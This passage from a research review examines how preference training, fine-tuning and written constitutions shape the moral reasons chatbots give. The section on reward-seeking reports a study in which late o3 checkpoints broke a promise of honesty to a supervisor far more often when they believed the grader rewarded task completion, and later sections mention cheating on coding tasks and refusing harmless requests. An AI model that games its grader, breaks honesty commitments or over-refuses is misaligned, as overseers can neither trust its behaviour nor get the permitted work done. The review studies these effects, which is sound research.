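| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% |

If a model starts at 50/50, training with the penalty weight β at 1 gives it the same split as the raters, while with β at 0.1 its final odds are the raters' odds raised to the tenth power. The starting model still matters a lot, because a reason it almost never gave remains uncommon even under the weaker penalty.

Like the earlier example, these figures assume that the answers differ only in their reasons and that training reaches the optimum. They also assume that the chatbot has no other answers to choose from, and that the reward model learns the gap exactly and applies it to new questions. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same scores for all raters, so the 55% leads to the same result whether every rater leans slightly towards civic reasons or 55% of raters always want them and 45% never do. In the second case,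 nearly half the raters would get the reason they prefer in only 12% of answers.

Rewarding a kind of reason can make a model give it more often, at least when researchers do so deliberately. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for reasoning in line with one moral theory, then tested it on new scenarios with prompts that mentioned no theory. The score for utilitarian reasoning rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and in a separately trained model the score for deontological reasoning rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Rewarding virtue ethics had little effect, apparently because the base model already leaned that way. Ordinary raters, however, are only trying to pick the better answer and may not notice which kind of reason it gives.

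### What an audit of the data can show

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) studied which values preference datasets contain. They drew up seven categories of values from philosophy and related fields, and five annotators labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, a large public set of comparisons from Anthropic. The annotators agreed closely on the 200 texts that all five labelled (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The team trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and judged 84% correct.

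| Category | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets lean towards useful information and away from civic values. But the labels describe whole conversations, including the user's question. In one of their examples of justice, a user asks how to buy a slave, and the assistant asks whether the user is sure. The topic of justice comes from the question, and the reply gives hardly any reason.

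This also explains why the preferred and rejected columns are nearly identical. In HH-RLHF, the two texts in a pair are the same up to the assistant's last reply. The classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, so in longer conversations it probably never reached the part that differed. The match between the columns is therefore not evidence that raters are indifferent to values. The other two datasets can't be used to test this either, because the team labelled only one answer per question in each.

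The audit is more useful as evidence that raters had few chances to reward or penalise a civic reason. If 1.76% of HH-RLHF concerns justice or rights, that is about 3,000 of its 169,000 pairs, and in many of those both answers may have given the same civic reason.

### Which answers win

A comparison can teach a reward model about registers only if the two answers use different ones. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the differences a dataset contains from those raters care about. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder to break the result into 32 features. On average, about four features were active in each pair. A language model described each feature after reading examples, and another model checked the descriptions on 300 further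 pairs. They then measured how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

They did this for seven datasets and removed questions with objectively correct answers. In three of the best known, HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena, the features mostly concern style, directness and refusals. On LMArena, a website where users vote on pairs of answers, headings and lists raised the win rate by 19 points, while refusing lowered it by 31. No feature in these three datasets clearly matches an order of worth. With only 32 features per dataset, the method could miss uncommon differences, but the paired answers don't seem to differ much in the registers they use.

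Community Alignment is an exception because its creators had one model write four answers to each prompt and told it to make the answers reflect diverse values, so they differ much more in content. The table below lists the features closest to registers. The matching is illustrative, and the table reverses the sign where Movva and colleagues describe a feature as the absence of a theme.

| Theme in the answer | Nearest register | Change in win rate | Implied share of wins |
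|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | Domestic | +17 points | 58.5% |
| Minimalist, budget-friendly, traditional choices | Market, loosely | 0 | 50% |
| Social justice, the environment, or AI and data | Civic or green | −5 | 47.5% |
| Tradition, history, cultural heritage | Domestic | −6 | 47% |
| Luxury and exclusivity | Fame, loosely | −10 | 45% |
| Economic or financial framing | Market | −14 | 43% |
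| Community and social ties | Domestic, loosely | −20 | 40% |
| Sustainability | Green | −34 | 33% |

The last column follows from the team's definition of the change, which compares pairs where the first answer has more of the theme with pairs where the second does. Several of these effects are larger than the 55% preference in the library example, which would appear as +10 points. Under the same assumptions, with β at 0.1, training would cut economic framing from half of all answers to about 6%.

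Raters do not necessarily dislike market or green reasons. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand for the sake of the planet. Movva and colleagues think sustainability lost because it was irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Irrelevance may also explain the results for most themes in the table, since the strongest positive feature in the dataset, at +36 points, was giving concrete suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or systemic critique. Of the two clearly domestic themes, raters favoured cautious choices that respect authority but slightly disfavoured talk of heritage.

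Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on these choices could penalise sustainability even in answers to questions where the topic matters. For example, it might give a low score to an answer that mentions Riverside's boiler, even if the council had asked which closure would cut emissions.

The raters' backgrounds also affect the result. The preference for traditional choices varied significantly between countries, and the preference about sustainability varied with both country and politics. The effect of economic framing was among the most uniform. Recruiting raters from different countries could therefore change how a reward model scores domestic reasons, even if the instructions stay the same.

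The 32 features predicted which answer won with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. Some of what the reward model learned beyond these features could be about kinds of reasons. Movva and colleagues also estimated each feature's effect separately, controlling only for length, so answers with a given theme may lose because they tend to have some other fault.

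### How people rate moral explanations

Experiments on moral advice come closer to measuring what people think of a model's reasons. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier study by the same team, people also rated a GPT model's moral explanations above those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small.

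*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found much the same. In that study, 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human ones without knowing which was which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style. The study used only ten pairs of texts, and university undergraduates wrote the human ones. The objection about style is serious because a fluent paragraph can easily seem more thoughtful than a hasty one that gives the same reason.

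Appiah is a professional writer, so poor prose can't explain his lower ratings, but his column still reads very differently from a chatbot's answer. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to reduce this difference. That controls for some of the style, but the advice and the reasons for it could still differ.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) found in *The Moral Turing Test* that people agreed less with judgements they believed came from a model, regardless of who wrote them. This bias should mostly cancel out in preference training, because raters usually compare two model answers.

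To isolate the effect of the kind of reason, an experiment would have to vary the reason while keeping the decision and the style the same. No published experiment appears to have done this. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which a chatbot used either utilitarian or rule-based logic, and the researchers varied its tone separately. But the utilitarian chatbot accepted a harmful trade-off that the rule-based one refused, so participants who trusted the rule-based one more may simply have agreed with its decision.

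Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, varied whether a model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or none for its advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and altruism. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. This suggests that people pay limited attention to reasons unless something looks wrong with them, so they might not notice a switch from civic to industrial reasons. But Landes and colleagues measured whether people changed their own moral judgements, whereas raters in preference training see two answers side by side, which makes a difference in reasons easier to spot.

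Researchers could run the missing experiment cheaply by writing pairs of answers that make the same decision in the same style and at the same length but give different kinds of reasons, then asking people which justification is better. About 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference for one kind of reason at the usual 5% significance level. The comparisons would need to cover many different decisions, because people who prefer civic reasons for decisions about libraries might prefer other kinds for decisions about used cars.

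### What reward models inherit

Developers normally build a reward model by further training an existing language model to produce scores, so it may start with leanings that don't come from raters. Christian and colleagues tested this on ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama.

Researchers have since reused a method from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In the original paper, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

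Christian and colleagues extended this to 54 wordings of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They looked up the scored words in two lists made by psychologists, one for moral foundations and one for *agency* (individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills") and *communion* (relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked communion words lower. The order reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect approval. On average, five of Gemma's ten top-scoring answers were communion words and none were agency words, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 respectively for Llama.

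For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models also ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the result for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both questions, possibly just because it assigns those words a higher probability as answers.

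The difference in agency and communion was already present in the Gemma and Llama models, including versions that had only been pretrained. To see whether preference data removes it, the team trained new reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama with identical settings and data. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Gemma or Llama after 100,000.

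The language model thus influences the result by setting the starting probabilities in the formula. If the developer builds the reward model from the same model family, the language model's tendencies also affect the scores. If paired answers rarely differ in register, the reward model would presumably keep most of the score it inherited for that register, since the raters' choices would contain little information to correct it.

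One-word answers, however, are very different from justifications. Calling "Success" the greatest thing ever isn't an appeal to efficiency, and a reward model that scores "Love" highly may not favour domestic reasons for closing a library. None of these audits tested this directly, but researchers could, because a reward model gives a score to any text. They could score the five library sentences in many paraphrases, all with the same decision, and calculate the gap in scores between registers.

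### When a model learns what its grader wants

In the formula, training makes rewarded answers more likely even if the model has no idea who is scoring it. But a capable model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

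A reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The team therefore changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewarded and what others wanted. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one behaviour and the users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then follows its own grader's preference, the model is reward-seeking. To check the method, the team applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party.

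They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. This run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
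|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents made the early version break the promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their response to conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

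If a chatbot treated reasons as o3 treated quotation marks, it would give civic reasons when it expected a grader to reward them and might switch to industrial ones when it expected a different grader. Its choice of reasons would then reflect what it had learned about graders, and a count made under test conditions might not hold elsewhere. The experiment does not show that this happens. The grader in the documents was an automated code checker, and the team measured actions and coding style, not explanations. They limit their claims to the tasks they tested and note that a model may think about graders when programming but rely on other habits in conversation. The versions of o3 they used also lacked the safety training that released models receive.

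The method would suit a study of reasons. One copy of a chatbot could read documents in which graders reward appeals to equality and users prefer appeals to efficiency, and another copy could read documents with those preferences swapped. Both copies would then justify closing Riverside, and coders would label the reasons without knowing which copy gave them.

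## Models compared before and after preference training

A bias in the preference data matters to users only if the chatbot learns it. The most direct test is to compare saved copies (*checkpoints*) of one model from before and after preference training.

Chatbots from different companies are much harder to compare. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) points out that Claude learned from a constitution and human feedback, Gemini from other models' feedback, and DeepSeek from rewards for checkable answers. Their pretraining text differs too. If Claude gave more civic reasons than DeepSeek, any of these differences could be the cause.

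Refusals can also be mistaken for moral differences. An earlier study found GPT-4o less utilitarian about the trolley problem than a reasoning model, o1-mini. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test with four then-current OpenAI models and more prompts, and found that GPT-4o's low score came from safety refusals triggered by the wording "Should I...?" All the models gave utilitarian answers when asked "Is it morally permissible...?" Preference training also changes when a model refuses, so researchers comparing checkpoints need to count refusals separately.

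The format of the question also affects the results. Chatbots are trained to use a *chat template*, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, but base models are not. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much more probability a model gives to a rule-breaking option when it plays the person deciding than when it judges someone else. For OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the difference after supervised fine-tuning was +0.033 with the template and −0.019 without it. Comparing a model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after preference training avoids this problem, since both versions can use the same template.

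### Four models before and after DPO

Samway and colleagues compared the kinds of reasons four open models gave before and after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. They used checkpoints that the models' developers had published, and each checkpoint answered the self-driving car dilemmas three times. On their scale, 1 means that all the reasons are consequentialist and −1 means that all are deontological.

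| Model | Developer | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 0.26 | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Allen Institute for AI | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Allen Institute for AI | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Instella 3B | AMD | 0.26 | 0.33 | +0.07 |

(Some changes differ by 0.01 from the scores beside them because of rounding.)

After DPO, the three larger models moved towards deontological reasons and the smallest moved away from them. The changes were modest. A fall of 0.15 in the score means that 7.5% of the weighted rationales switched from one class to the other. Asking for the decision before the reasons changed the average score across all the models in the study by 0.18, which is more than DPO changed the score of any model.

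Four pairs are too few to establish a general rule. If DPO pushed each model in a random direction, at least three of the four would still move the same way 62.5% of the time. The average change is about −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to +0.09 if we treat the four models as a sample of all models. Three of the models also come from one institute, which limits the sample's variety. Samway and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at encoding moral principles, or that the training data may matter. The results can't separate these explanations, because Instella is both the smallest model and the only one from AMD.

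After DPO, all four models also saved the larger group more often. Instella's score for this rose from 0.50 to 0.62, for example, and Tülu's from 0.80 to 0.88. Yet three of the models gave a smaller share of consequentialist reasons, such as saving the most lives, than before. This may be because a model can defend saving five people by saying that every life has equal worth, which counts as a deontological reason. Across the study, models that appealed to equal worth more often before deciding also tended to save the larger group more often.

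If that is what happened, DPO moved these models towards something like the civic register. But the score combines eight deontological rationales, including choosing at random and obeying the law, so it doesn't show which became more common. Researchers could find out from Samway and colleagues' labels without running a new experiment.

### How supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained models themselves, which let them control the data and save checkpoints throughout. They started from four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on one of two public datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and a chatbot) or Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers). They then ran preference training on the fine-tuned models with UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF.

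Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They adapted the questions from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset, PRISM. One question is, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

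*Drift magnitude* is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. When Llama 3 3B was fine-tuned on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, so most of the change happened in the first tenth of fine-tuning.

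The dataset largely determined which way the model's stance shifted. After training on Alpaca, the same model was hardly more neutral (+0.01) but more supportive of immigration (+0.15). This matches the training data, in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat texts were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca texts were supportive. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach opinions about immigration.

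Preference training with the ordinary datasets changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues compared DPO with two other methods. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) uses a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned version. *Simple preference optimisation* (SimPO) trains directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, but without comparing the model to the fine-tuned version. In the published examples for UltraFeedback, most stances moved by 0.13 or less.

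Bhatia and colleagues report minimal or no drift from preference training, which slightly understates the change. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The SimPO increase is well over half the size of the large shift on immigration after training on WildChat.

They attribute the generally small changes to what they call a low *value gap*, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in each pair mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Obi et al. and Movva et al. had found something similar when they looked for values and themes in preference data. If both answers to a question about immigration are neutral, training the model to prefer one doesn't teach it which side to take.

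### What happened when the gap was wide

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with two answers written by a large Qwen model, one supporting a given position and one opposing it. In one version of the experiment, the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other, the opposing answer was.

The table shows how much the rewarded stance rose, averaged across the results that Bhatia and colleagues list for the 11 topics.

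| Fine-tuning data | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Llama 3 3B) | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| WildChat (Llama 3 3B) | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B in the Alpaca rows. This is almost certainly a copying error, so these rows could belong to either model.

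When the gap is wide, preference training can clearly change a model's stance. DPO did so most consistently. On abortion, DPO raised the WildChat model's probability of an opposing answer by 0.90, from 0.10 or below.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to what each method optimises. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, and they found that weakening the penalty allowed more drift. They say DPO works best when the fine-tuned model already gives the preferred answer a fairly high probability, so it should strengthen an existing stance more easily than create a new one. SimPO stops training the model towards the preferred answer once that answer is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin.

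These explanations only partly fit the results. PPO hardly moved the WildChat model, but it moved the Alpaca model more than DPO did when opposition was rewarded. The result for abortion is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO makes only partial progress towards an unlikely stance. DPO's formula also includes a penalty for drifting, so in theory it should reach the same result as PPO if both use the same β and train for long enough.

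Training settings may explain some of the difference, since DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 20 times as high as the rate for PPO and SimPO. The source of the answers probably matters too. PPO can only reward answers the model produces, and the WildChat model was mostly neutral, so it may have produced few opposing answers to reward. DPO learns from answers that somebody else has already written. The same would apply to reasons, so PPO could hardly teach a chatbot to defend library closures by appealing to tradition if the chatbot never mentioned tradition.

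### The same stance for different reasons

*Value Drifts* measures models' stances, so it would miss a change only in their reasons. If a chatbot supported closing Riverside throughout training but switched from industrial reasons to civic ones, its drift magnitude would be zero.

When preference training changes a model's stance, it probably changes the model's reasons too. In one sample pair from the widened-gap dataset, the answer in favour of the death penalty cites public safety and deterrence, while the answer against it cites wrongful executions and the hope of rehabilitation. A model that learns to give the second answer will also learn its arguments. But Bhatia and colleagues didn't label the arguments. The two answers in an ordinary preference pair usually take the same side, and nobody has measured whether they give different kinds of reasons for it.

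*Value Drifts* and the MoralLens comparison don't really conflict, because DPO could leave a model's opinion on immigration unchanged and still change how it argues about car crashes. The sizes of the effects are also compatible, since DPO changed the share of deontological reasons by at most 7.5 percentage points, which Bhatia and colleagues would count as small. The four MoralLens models were also trained on their own developers' data, which may have had a wider gap than UltraFeedback. The MoralLens comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of each model's style of reasoning was already in place by then.

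*RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence on that last point. It contains 13,914 short stories in which a person's roles clash, such as one about a researcher with a paper deadline and a sick child. The model had to say which role should come first and briefly explain why, and the team sorted the explanations by Schwartz's values. They tested two open model families at three stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the final instruct model.

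Training changed which roles the models favoured. For example, OLMo 2 32B's preference for family roles fell from 56.9% in the base model to 42.9% in the final one. These figures only measure choices, and a model could favour family less often but still explain that choice in the same way. The final stage of OLMo 2 included reinforcement learning as well as DPO, so preference training may not be the cause.

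The explanations relied heavily on a few values. GPT-4.1, which the team also tested, explained its preference for family roles almost entirely by benevolence (over 85%) and cited security most often for jobs (49%). The benevolence figure doesn't show a general preference for domestic reasons. Benevolence is close to both care and the domestic register, and family dilemmas prompt such reasons from any model.

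Shin and colleagues also found that power, stimulation and hedonism were rare in the explanations of all the models they examined. Power is the Schwartz value closest to market and fame reasons. If it is already rare in base models, preference training can't be the main reason that chatbots seldom mention money or prestige in such dilemmas. The rarity may partly reflect the dilemmas themselves, though, since a story about a sick child gives a model little reason to mention either.

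### Preferences that arrive with the examples

Later work on a much larger model supports the finding that supervised fine-tuning matters most. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning, using Gemini's usual examples. The team compared these with the released versions, which had also gone through the remaining training stages.

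The two kinds of model behaved very similarly. The team tested how often the models made the wrong choice in alignment dilemmas, refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones and cheated on a programming task. It also searched their responses to 50,000 real user prompts for unwanted behaviour. The similarity surprised the team, who warn that it may not hold for other developers' models or future versions of Gemini.

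None of these tests classified the reasons the models gave, and a model that refuses the same requests after reinforcement learning might explain its refusals differently. Still, the result makes it more plausible that much of how a chatbot justifies its decisions comes from the examples it imitates.

Preference training may still be responsible, because the examples used in supervised fine-tuning often come from another chatbot that has already been through it. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of its neutral texts and found that 62% were refusals, a pattern they believe came from that model. A base model that trains on these conversations can learn the results of OpenAI's preference training without having any of its own. If researchers measured only that model, the effect would appear to come from supervised fine-tuning.

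In a controlled experiment, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that student models picked up their teacher models' leanings from ordinary tasks that contained no explicit opinion questions. The teachers came from a set of models trained on survey questions to which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. The share of examples that followed each group varied from 0 to 100%.

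The main experiment compared five training sequences. All began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with DPO, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score better than the rest. On questions the training data covered, every sequence exaggerated the imbalance in the data, so a majority of examples for one group became an even larger majority in the model's answers. The sequences that ended in GRPO exaggerated it least. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the mix in the data.

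Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a lean in the models' opinions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix removed it, whatever the model had learned before. DPO on balanced data left the lean mostly in place, and removing a strong lean took a clear majority of examples from the other side. This agrees with the finding in *Value Drifts* that preference training tends to build on what fine-tuning has established. But the models picked options in a multiple-choice survey, so the experiment shows how opinions spread and doesn't directly measure reasons. If reasons behave the same way, a developer who wanted a chatbot to use more kinds of reasons would do better to change the example answers used in fine-tuning than to add a few balanced comparisons.

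In a follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind's team reports that deleting training examples that display an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait. Training on examples that aren't about values can also change a model's values. According to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), fine-tuning a model on general helpfulness examples damaged its moral reasoning more than fine-tuning it on code did.

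Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of two chatbots built on the same pretrained Llama 3.1 also suggests that the early stages of post-training matter. The test measured how much an incentive, such as a bonus for reporting false hospital waiting times, raised the probability that a model would choose an option that broke a rule. The increase was small for Meta's version (0.028), and there was no detectable increase for Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's version. Tülu already showed none after supervised fine-tuning. DPO did, however, make Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 slightly more likely to take the advantageous option even without an incentive (by 0.017 and 0.011). The test measured choices rather than justifications, but its results are good evidence that models with identical pretraining can end up with different moral behaviour.

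### Fewer kinds of answer

A model's stance can also stay the same while its answers become more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how much a model's answers differed in meaning after each stage of training. One model, Think, lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, while another, Instruct, lost it mainly during DPO. Think's losses were worst on tasks where people's values differ, including a 78% drop on PRISM, the source of Bhatia and colleagues' questions. The paper attributes these losses to the fine-tuning data, which came from only two teacher models.

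The result for Instruct suggests that DPO can remove much of the variety in a model's answers, so a stable stance in *Value Drifts* doesn't mean that DPO left the answers unchanged. Less variety in meaning probably brings less variety in reasons, although answers can also become more alike in structure or detail while using the same mix of registers. Calculating the entropy of the registers at each checkpoint would show whether the reasons become less varied.

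Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. In the same study, a model that went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept about 93% of its original variety. But the effect depends heavily on the reward. When *MoralReason* rewarded utilitarian reasoning, the scores for deontology and virtue ethics fell almost to zero (0.014 and 0.022).

A benchmark may not penalise this kind of narrowing. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) reports that training methods designed to preserve varied answers did not necessarily score higher on MoReBench than methods that maximise the reward. But MoReBench checks each answer against a list of criteria, so a model can do well by giving the same kinds of good reasons every time.

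### When training changes the wording of moral arguments

Reinforcement learning can also change how a model words its reasons, which makes them harder to count. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. Each prompt assigned one of five ethical theories. The model wrote eight arguments, judged them against each other in pairs, and received a higher reward for those that won more often.

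The model's arguments used words such as "must" and "should" much more often in the second pass through the dilemmas than in the first, an increase of about one standard deviation. They also used "because" less often and "thus" more often. The arguments had shifted from explaining claims to stating what follows from them. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call this a change of "register", the linguistic term for a style of language.

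The change was much the same under all five theories, and the team concludes that the model learned a style rather than a doctrine. When the prompt asked for a Kantian argument, the model's use of Kantian vocabulary even fell, from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. The evidence about style is convincing, but the prompts always assigned a theory, so the experiment can't show whether the training would have changed which theory the model chose on its own.

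The trained model also accepted the assumptions in users' questions in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2% before training. The wording of a question could therefore have more effect on the reasons it gives. If a resident asks how the council can justify wasting money on Riverside, a model that accepts the premise will probably give reasons about money.

The change in style raises a doubt about the MoralLens result too. Deontological reasons are about duties, which people usually express with "must" and "should". If DPO also made the OLMo models more emphatic, the model judge may have labelled some of their reasons as deontological because of the wording. "We must save the five" is a consequentialist reason if the speaker cares only about the number of deaths. Samway and colleagues didn't check their judge on answers from before and after DPO. They could rewrite a sample of the later answers without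 words like "must" and "should" and see whether the judge's labels change.

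## Written constitutions and the reasons models give

Preference comparisons show which answer a rater preferred but rarely why. A constitution states the developer's preferences in words, and some developers now also explain the reasons for their rules. A model trained on such a document could learn those reasons as well as the rules, and anyone can read the document and guess which kinds of reasons the model will favour. The guess is hard to check because developers usually change many other things between models.

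### From a principle to a training example

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method for training a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The method replaces those labels with a short list of principles.

In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the better answer in each pair according to a principle drawn at random from the list. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses it to train the final chatbot.

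The first stage can carry a principle's wording directly into the model's answers. Suppose one principle is "Treat all residents as equals", and the model's first draft recommends closing Riverside because Hill Street lends more books per staff hour. The model will probably criticise the draft for ignoring the people who would lose their only library, then add a sentence about equal access. The final training example contains that sentence but not the principle, so the chatbot learns that good answers about libraries mention equal access.

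The second stage can reward one register over another, although it adds no wording of its own. One principle in ten could be enough to create a strong lean. Suppose only one of ten principles concerns equality, and the judge compares a civic and an industrial justification for the same closure. It picks the civic answer 95% of the time when it draws the equality principle and 50% of the time otherwise. The civic answer then wins 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50%, or 54.5% of comparisons. That is almost the same as the 55% preference in the earlier example, and under the same assumptions (β at 0.1, both reasons equally common at the start) it would raise the civic share to about 86%.

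The researchers also wanted the assistant to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them. So from the start, this kind of training has shaped the reasons models give for refusing. Its effect on the reasons they give for other decisions was incidental.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, describe two later ways to train models on written rules. One breaks the rules into yes-or-no statements, such as "the answer contains profanity", and turns the results into a score, so little of the rules' wording can reach the model. The other, *deliberative alignment*, teaches the model to reason through the developer's safety rules before it answers. The rules' wording may then appear in the model's reasoning just before it writes a justification, where it can influence the justification much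 more directly.

### What the developers' documents appeal to

Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-purpose Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith are its lead authors, and its listed contributors include several Claude models. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank answers, so the document can influence Claude's wording at both stages.

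Anthropic's constitution for Claude is 84 pages long and explains to Claude the reasons behind the values it sets out, according to an analysis by Mor, Abend and colleagues hosted by the University of Oxford. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately chose to explain its intentions and reasons thoroughly. Askell told Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that the whole document is addressed to Claude because the document plays such a strong role in training.

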